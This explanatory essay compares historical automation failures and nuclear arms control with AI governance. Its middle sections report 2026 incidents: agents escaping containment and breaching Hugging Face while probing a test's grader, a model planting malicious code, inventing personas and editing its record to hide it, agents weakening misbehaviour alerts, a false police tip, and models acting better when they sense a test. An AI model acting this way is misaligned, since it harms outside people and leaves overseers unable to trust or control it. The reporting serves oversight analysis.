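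Petrov later said he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Sunlight had reflected off high clouds at an unusual angle, and the satellites' sensors had registered it as rocket exhaust. The false alarm caused no other damage, but Petrov's career suffered because his superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date.

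The Soviet government never published an investigation, so this account relies mostly on interviews that Petrov and his former commander gave after the Soviet Union collapsed. The common claim that Petrov saved the world is probably too strong. He had no power to launch anything, and specialists on Soviet forces doubt that the leadership would have fired on satellite data alone. But the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier and tension was high, so passing on a false warning that night was especially risky. The human override worked because it was part of the normal procedure, in which the computers could issue warnings but not act on them.

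### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a program that could act without anyone's approval and released it onto the early internet on 2 November 1988. According to the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he wanted to expose weak computer security with a "worm" that would spread from machine to machine without slowing them down. Each copy checked whether a new machine already had the worm. Morris expected administrators to block the worm by making their machines falsely report that they had it, so he programmed it to copy itself one time in seven even when a machine reported having it.

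Robert Morris badly underestimated how often copies of his 1988 worm would check whether a computer was already infected. The worm was programmed to install another copy one time in seven even when the computer reported that it was. A machine checked 70 times would therefore end up with about ten extra copies, each checking other machines in turn. Computers at universities and military sites slowed down or crashed within hours. The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet, but that was little more than a guess. A federal appeals court put the cost of dealing with it at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site.

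When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Many administrators disconnected their machines, but this also cut them off from colleagues who were emailing one another possible cures. Programmers at several universities took the worm apart and circulated fixes within about a day, and most sites recovered within several days. Morris received three years' probation and a fine of $10,050.

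### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had missed one of eight servers when installing new code. The new code reused a marker that, on the missed server, still switched on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 programmers had also moved the code that counted completed trades, which Power Peg needed in order to stop.

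After the market opened, the eighth server responded to 212 ordinary customer orders by sending millions of its own. These produced more than four million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed another $3.15 billion of shares that it did not have.

Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but couldn't identify the cause. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running Power Peg too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Someone could have disconnected the servers from the market much earlier. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, so staff tried to diagnose the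 fault while the system was still trading. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million, and a competitor merged with it the next year.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had probably never heard of MCAS, the software that was pushing down the nose of their aircraft. Boeing had added it to the 737 MAX because the plane's larger engines tended to make the nose rise in some manoeuvres. MCAS could lower the nose by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. It relied on a single sensor at a time and could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. If the pilots corrected the movement, it could start again five seconds later.

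On 29 October 2018 that sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators found that the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, who corrected it less strongly. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, and finished their flight.

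After the crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots of those switches. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. The motor came back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault and react within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which is one reason the manuals and training left it out. Missing information explains much more of this than the rusty flying skills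 that Bainbridge feared.

Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The revised MCAS compares readings from two sensors, acts only once per event, and can't push the nose down with more force than a pilot can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had described failures like Knight's in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought two properties made a system dangerous. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that nobody can intervene in time. When a system has both properties, small faults will eventually combine into an accident. Perrow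 called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, not because they happen often. Safety devices may not help, since they add more parts that can interact.

Knight fits this theory well. Leftover code, a reused marker, a missed server and unread emails would each have done little damage alone, but together they nearly destroyed the firm before anyone understood them. Tight coupling also explains the speed of the worm. In 1983 the coupling was looser because a warning had to pass through several people before a launch.

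The 737 MAX crashes fit Perrow's idea of a system accident less well. A faulty sensor made the software lower the nose, which is an easy failure to understand, and Boeing had seen the danger in its own simulator. Perrow distinguished such single-component failures from system accidents, and thought the single-component kind was more common. Calling the crashes inevitable would understate Boeing's responsibility.

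Perrow's critics point to organisations that have run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with few disasters. Researchers at Berkeley, for example, studied US aircraft carriers, where crews train constantly and even a junior sailor can halt a landing. Other critics complain that Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling in advance, which makes his theory hard to apply until an accident has happened. Neither objection undermines his practical advice. If people can't be sure of understanding a failure in time, they need a way to stop the system first.

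### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

All four machines did what their instructions or circuits made them do. AI agents choose many of their own steps, and in 2026 several developers reported that agents had chosen steps nobody had approved.

The worst case began during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes research models that the company ran as many separate agents, mostly without internet access or any permitted way to contact one another. On 12 May, an agent left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Agents soon used the service as a message board, and by late May some had reached the internet.

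OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who later dealt with the problem did not grasp its significance. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they decided to let the evaluation continue. In early July the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, inadvertently erasing the board, and restarted its tests.

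One of those tests, ExploitGym, requires each agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were probably impossible. On 8 July, agents that were stuck set up a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside study that OpenAI allowed on its premises, estimates that about 1,200 agents took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models and data.

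The agents obtained some private data and credentials and took full control of at least one Hugging Face server. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions in four and a half days, as the newspaper columnist Cho reports, and one of its AI systems raised the alarm. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own network led OpenAI to start stopping the tests, and the next day it connected the break-in to its agents. By then the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

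METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags when they attacked Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for information about the scoring program rather than for the answers, because they had concluded from published descriptions of ExploitGym that the program would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version did not include that check. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, and breaking into Hugging Face's systems did not improve their score.

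OpenAI gives several reasons for the agents' behaviour. A training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible reinforced elaborate forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. The agents also rarely gave up on a task, even an impossible one, and they adopted goals from one another. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data, but METR estimates that the great majority of agents using the board at the height of the attack had joined in.

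These findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and had the right to redact what they published. The training in May was outside their scope. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The original agents had altered parts of some of these transcripts.

### The UK test of Mythos 5

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well seven models could break into a simulated network. Unlike OpenAI, which had tried to keep its agents off the internet, AISI deliberately gave its agents access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organisations in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Those 17 actions occurred in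 nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no harm from the runs, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

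The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself.

AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the agent had to go beyond the task to succeed, though in others the agent went beyond it despite having everything it needed. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

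The agent's written reasoning often described the maintainer as part of the simulation, which could have seemed to excuse the attack. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack with simulated tools. They edited the summary of the agent's earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone, but it attacked just as often. With all 16 pieces included, it attacked in every replay. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the agent still attacked in three of 25 replays.

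Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they had said attacking would cause harm.

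The replays are strong evidence that the agent did not simply lack information, but weaker evidence that it would ignore its operator, because the warning appeared in a summary of its own work rather than in the operator's instructions. Models may also have recognised that the replays were simulated. The researchers left out one OpenAI model for that reason, and they suspect the newest Anthropic model in the comparison behaved better partly because it was more aware that someone might be testing it.

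Anthropic's own replays, which started from a particular point in the original run, showed larger differences between models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, while three other models did so in 0–13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic had problems in its own testing too. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests, the first time in April. An outside company had built the tests. Their instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had given it access by mistake. Anthropic later counted four such incidents. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that in one, an unreleased model stopped when it realised that its target was real. In another, Mythos 5 carried on despite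 evidence that it was on the real internet.

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) were less harmful but closer to ordinary work. Some involved US government websites. An unreleased model was asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but submitted the real form when the copy failed to load. While working for a company researcher rather than in a test, Mythos 5 obtained public data that a state agency normally charges for. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

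The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, writing as a person who remembered seeing someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. Nobody had forbidden the model to submit forms, and Anthropic thinks it was producing sample text rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police filed the tip as spam. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic didn't find the tip until 28 September, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

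### Malfunction and chosen means

Knight's server ran Power Peg because it was following fixed instructions in a situation the programmers had not foreseen, not because it was pursuing a goal. The problem ended when Knight stopped the code. OpenAI's agents had an assigned goal and looked for ways to reach it. When OpenAI rebuilt its shared service in July, it removed the message board and repaired known weaknesses, but by 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet. Engineers can end a malfunction by fixing the fault, but an agent that chooses its own means may try another route when one is closed, unless the engineers also change what it is inclined to do.

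The Morris worm could get past an administrator's false answer only because Morris had anticipated that defence and written the one-in-seven rule to defeat it. The worm could not invent a response to a defence he had not considered.

An AI agent can also malfunction as older software does, in a way that resembles the Knight case much more than the Hugging Face one. *AI's real danger is not the future*, in The Indian Express, describes a project in Bengaluru that used the coding agent Claude Code to clear out temporary files. A misplaced quotation mark or a similar error turned the command into one that deleted the project's records. The agent took four minutes to recognise what the command was doing, and a safety system then twice blocked it from stopping the deletion. The project lost about 15% of its records, including photographs of inscriptions and temples.

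The two groups also differ in how long people took to notice the problem and how long they took to stop it:

| Episode | From first harm to detection | From detection to stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | Seconds | The crew never did |
| Knight Capital | Minutes | Most of the 45 minutes |
| Morris worm | Hours | A day or more |
| Mythos 5 in the UK test | Three days | Within an hour |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Eight days, for OpenAI | OpenAI began the same day |
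| False tip to the police | 72 days | There was nothing left to stop |

In the older cases, people soon knew they were in trouble but could not work out what to do in time. In 2026, the operators could have stopped their agents quite easily but did not realise they needed to, because hundreds of agents were working at once, each producing a long record that nobody was reading. The agents were not too fast for people to follow. The 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face case amount to fewer than three a minute, while Knight was making 1,500 trades a second.

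### Preview or containable failure?

In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), Bengio calls the July incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control" of AI. "Preview" is a careful word, since the operators regained control soon after they noticed the problem. The incidents therefore do not meet the strict definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, though they arguably meet the looser definition in the European code of practice.

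Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that people have treated several different failures as one. OpenAI's agents broke out of containment, Anthropic's earlier tests had an accidental internet connection, and AISI connected its agents to the internet on purpose. In all three cases, he told Scientific American, nobody was monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." On this reading, people made ordinary mistakes with dangerous equipment, and standard precautions will prevent a repeat.

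OpenAI's findings largely support Martin on what went wrong in July. The company had software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later tests, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it had the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluation, and rare behaviour still turns up at that scale.

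Martin's reading is less convincing as a forecast, because it assumes that monitors will keep working as models improve. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that motivated reasoning makes misbehaviour harder to catch, since a monitor that reads an agent's false justification may accept it. They report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident for that reason. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing everyday programming on two internal tasks, rather than taking a hacking test, had weakened or switched off alerts in the system that watches for misbehaviour. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

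## Which lessons of nuclear arms control carry over to AI?

In the incidents of 2026, companies failed to monitor agents in their own tests. A government that wanted to limit AI worldwide would also have to monitor other countries' systems. Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons after 1945. Their first joint attempt to control them failed within a year, and the treaty that partly succeeded two decades later required much less.

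### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The United States needed a proposal for the commission, so Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 for the State Department. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) consider it the most detailed American plan of the period.

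The consultants thought inspection alone would not work. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, run the mines and refineries, and have a monopoly on every activity with a military use. Countries could still do research and generate power. The monopoly would make cheating easier to recognise, because anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose.

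The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would gain a decisive lead if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages once the authority existed. The plan set out no immediate punishment for cheating and, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, depended on American and Soviet cooperation. The consultants also mistakenly believed the authority could supply "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a weapon.

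### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN commission, changed the plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no country able to veto it in the Security Council. He left mining and refining to private industry. He also wanted the plan to start with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what the Soviets had and then withdraw, having given up little.

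Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, so each side was asking the other to take the first irreversible step. Under his plan, countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

Baruch objected most to the veto, although the veto probably made little difference. If a major power broke the agreement, the only real sanction was war, and a veto could not prevent the other powers from going to war. In December 1946, 10 of the commission's 12 members voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it. The world's nuclear arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

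The usual lesson is that a country will reject a plan that locks in its rival's lead. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that explains the Soviet refusal this way and warns against similar proposals for AI. But Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had grown more distrustful of each other since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, both were negotiating largely for propaganda while continuing to work on their bombs. A fairer plan would probably have failed too, so the advice about fairness is sensible, but this case is weak evidence for it.

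### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Countries began signing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1968. It let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons, and they promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours weren't secretly building a bomb.

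The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks the second promise much as an auditor checks a company's stock. Each country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, weigh and measure samples, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to notice quickly if roughly enough material for one bomb goes missing, a threshold the IAEA sets at eight kilograms for plutonium.

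Audits work less well on undeclared material. Iraq belonged to the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then gained wider rights to visit undeclared sites, though only in countries that agree to them. Inspectors also depend on other governments to act on their findings. Samples they took in North Korea in 1992 showed that the country had understated its plutonium production, but it announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

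The treaty has still done better than many people expected. In the 1960s President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) counts only ten that have ever acquired it, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. India objected that it permanently allowed some countries to have the bomb and barred the rest.

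According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the NPT became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading further. They doubt the major powers will make a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

### What researchers have taken from the nuclear case

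Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review by the problem they address. Some look at the early years of a new technology, when few people know what it will do. Others deal with rivalry between states, with international institutions and agreements, or with safety rules inside a single country. Works in the last group draw on the regulation of nuclear power stations, and their lessons may be the easiest to use because they don't require rivals to agree. For example, a regulator can require a company to show that a risk is below a set limit before operating, instead of waiting for someone else to prove danger.

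Hatz finds that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful in three ways, even where the two differ. The comparison supplies concepts, provides warnings about policies that failed, and widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. One borrowed concept she describes is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a name modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which states deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Sabotage would require a state to notice a rival's project in time, and the analogy with nuclear strategy doesn't establish whether it would.

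The third use is the easiest to overrate. Zaidi and Dafoe show that governments can adopt radical ideas when a technology is spectacular and ordinary politics seems to have failed. In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic weapons, officially proposed to give them up. This is a good answer to the claim that no government would consider international control of AI, but because the proposal failed, it is weak evidence that a similar one would succeed.

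Zaidi and Dafoe's other lessons are about the people involved. Supporters of international control had different motives, and some changed their minds for practical reasons. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, became more cooperative after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations with the Soviets. Scientists had enough influence to write the American plan but could not stop Baruch from changing it three months later. He may have done so partly because he did not want to look like a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. Anyone designing an AI treaty should expect officials to change it for reasons that have little to do with AI.

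Toby Ord argues from the example of the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project that even if an AI developer's security were as tight as at Los Alamos, its main ideas would leak and its rivals would stay close behind. He is replying to the suggestion that much of the work on AI safety be left until a leading developer is close to building very powerful AI and can study it directly, which assumes that the developer will have time before its rivals catch up. Szilard's campaign suggests that secrecy can still gain some time, but a developer would be unwise to make its safety plans depend on it.

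Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can make decisions worse, because fewer people can point out mistakes, and can destroy the trust that cooperation needs. The American government already faces this complaint about AI. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. In September, advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask him to publish the framework behind the system.

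### The internet, encryption and genetic engineering

Vermeer compares nuclear technology with three others that governments or scientists have tried to manage:

| Feature | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risk | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less over time | No | No |
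| Physical parts that people can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe the field at the time of the Asilomar meeting, and the entry for the internet's risks describes its early years. American officials paid for much of the early internet and then let engineers and companies set the rules. Vermeer thinks this approach would suit AI only if the risks were small.

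Encryption is the most worrying precedent. From the 1970s the US National Security Agency tried to limit its spread, first by pressing another agency to stop funding the research and then through export controls. Determined users abroad got strong encryption anyway, and American software companies lost business. Manufacturers also built deliberately weak versions for export, which left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023, long after the government had abandoned most of the controls.

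Genetic engineering shows how much a moratorium depends on agreement about the risk. Biologists complied with the pause of 1974, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited despite official rules and public warnings. Some of his colleagues knew about the work and did not stop it. Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the dangers, though a shocking incident might change this.

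AI resembles nuclear technology in that only a few organisations can train the most capable models, and a government can find them. Once a company has published a model, however, anyone can copy it, and export controls then work about as poorly as they did against encryption software.

### Where the nuclear comparison weakens

Inspectors can count plutonium because a kilogram of it can be in only one place. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a thief can copy without removing the original. Spies copied bomb designs too, but a design is useless without uranium or plutonium, so governments concentrated on controlling the material. A stolen model is more like a stolen bomb, because the thief needs only enough computers to run it.

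Danger is also harder to measure in AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned a Soviet missile called the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz say this doesn't yet produce evidence all experts would accept. Even good instruments aren't enough to keep a treaty in force. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

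Governments built the first nuclear bombs, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI. A government can still bind those companies by law, as NPT members do with private operators of nuclear plants, so the difference mostly adds a legislative step. The government has to be willing to pass the law, and the companies have the money and expertise to oppose it.

AI's many uses are a more serious obstacle. In 1946 nobody knew what nuclear power would be worth, so giving up national control of uranium would have cost businesses little. But businesses already use AI throughout the economy. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump said in November he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

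Additional nuclear weapons also stop adding much security at some point. A country that can survive an attack and still destroy its enemy gains little from another thousand warheads, so it can agree to a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A government that expects each improvement to bring a further advantage has less reason to accept a limit, even if it trusts the inspectors.

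Shared fear was not enough to produce the nuclear agreements, though people often explain them by the shock of Hiroshima. The Baruch Plan failed only 16 months after the bombing, when everyone had seen what the bomb could do, and the NPT came more than 20 years later. Shared fear may still be necessary for an agreement, but AI has caused nothing comparable to Hiroshima, and experts still disagree about how dangerous it is. The attack on Hugging Face gave governments a real incident to discuss, but it killed nobody, and people could interpret it as ordinary carelessness.

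### Can chips play the part of uranium?

Even if nobody can count software, governments could try to count the specialised chips that companies use to train AI. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues argue for this because chips are physical, the most advanced models require a great many of them, and only a few companies can make the best chips or the machines that produce them. The researcher Mauricio Baker thinks that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking compliance with nuclear treaties, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods for checking in advance.

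Sastry and colleagues also describe the limits of comparing chips to uranium. Chips don't give off radiation, so a hidden store of them is harder to detect than hidden uranium. Controlling chips also does little about a model that someone has already trained and released, a problem uranium doesn't have. A large data centre is hard to hide because of its buildings and its demand for electricity, but an inspector inside one can't see whether the chips are being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions.

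The amount of hardware needed to train a dangerous AI model is also less fixed than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. Physics sets a rough minimum for the plutonium, although better designs need less. No such minimum is known for AI, and better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result. Suppose a treaty required inspection of any project with 100,000 chips because training a dangerous model took that many. If training became three times as efficient each year, about 11,000 chips would be enough two years later, and most of the projects the treaty was meant to cover would fall below the limit. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would subject more ordinary businesses to inspection.

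Companies can also use chips remotely by renting computing power in a foreign data centre, whereas a country that wants plutonium has to get it across a border. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those rented overseas, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

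Controlling chips can therefore achieve only part of what controlling uranium does. It can help governments find and slow the largest AI projects, but it can't show that a country has no dangerous AI. Unlike the NPT, the current American controls offer nothing in return for accepting limits. They only deny chips to China, which gives it a reason to make its own. The "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz also reviews, would offer countries a share of AI's benefits if they accept common safety rules.

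### A bomb does not pursue goals

Zaidi and Dafoe note that accidents with nuclear weapons are probably easier to prevent than accidents with AI, because bombs and reactors are not intelligent systems that adapt. Nuclear inspectors have to outwit a government that may be cheating, but they don't have to worry that stored plutonium will try to escape or help the government deceive them.

Inspectors of AI might have to guard against deception by the model as well as by its owner. OpenAI's agents have already weakened alerts that were supposed to report them, and researchers suspect that some models behave better when they recognise a test. A model could therefore mislead inspectors even if its owner had arranged the inspection in good faith.

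Even a perfect treaty would achieve less for AI than for nuclear weapons. If the proposed Atomic Development Authority had secured all the world's uranium, most of the danger would have been over. An international authority that owned all the most capable AI would remove the race between countries, which would help a great deal, but it would still have to keep its own systems under control. Nuclear agreements are mainly designed to stop people from diverting the technology to weapons, whereas preventing AI systems from running out of control also requires technical remedies.

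### The White House accord

Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI, signed the main American agreement on AI safety on 29 September 2026. The one-page document is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence; "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

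The accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord includes no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no standards for the audits.

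A former official who negotiated security agreements with companies makes a similar criticism in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories say they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, so a company that doesn't adopt them breaks no promise. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards.

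On 3 December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists. They make the promises more definite, but outsiders will be able to check only some of them:

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team | Whether it exists, but not what it has the power to stop |
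| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who it is, if the company says |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan for technical controls | The published plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | Only what the company publishes |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Whether it met, if the company says |

Stan points out that the accord's auditors have no deadline to finish their work. They will also work for the companies they examine and have no common standard to apply, whereas an IAEA inspector works for an international agency under rules that the inspected country did not write alone. The accord's auditors could still find problems, as financial auditors do, but financial auditors can rely on laws that punish companies for false accounts.

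Existing law does bind the companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies and expects to compel testimony and documents. A company that announced safety controls and then didn't use them might therefore face legal action for misleading the public, even though the accord can't be enforced. The accord also allows for its measures to become law later.

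### What the United States and China agreed

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. In a more general account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

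The understanding between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI addresses a real danger. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study in which some of the 12 AI models tested in simulated conflicts launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's commands. But nobody has published a text that could bind either country, and Bessent did not define a "major" action. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

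A rule requiring human involvement in targeting decisions would be much harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which can be counted. A drone looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target, and a country could switch between the two by changing its software. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Even an army that honestly followed the rule might then lose control to the system, because its officers could approve every recommendation within a few seconds.

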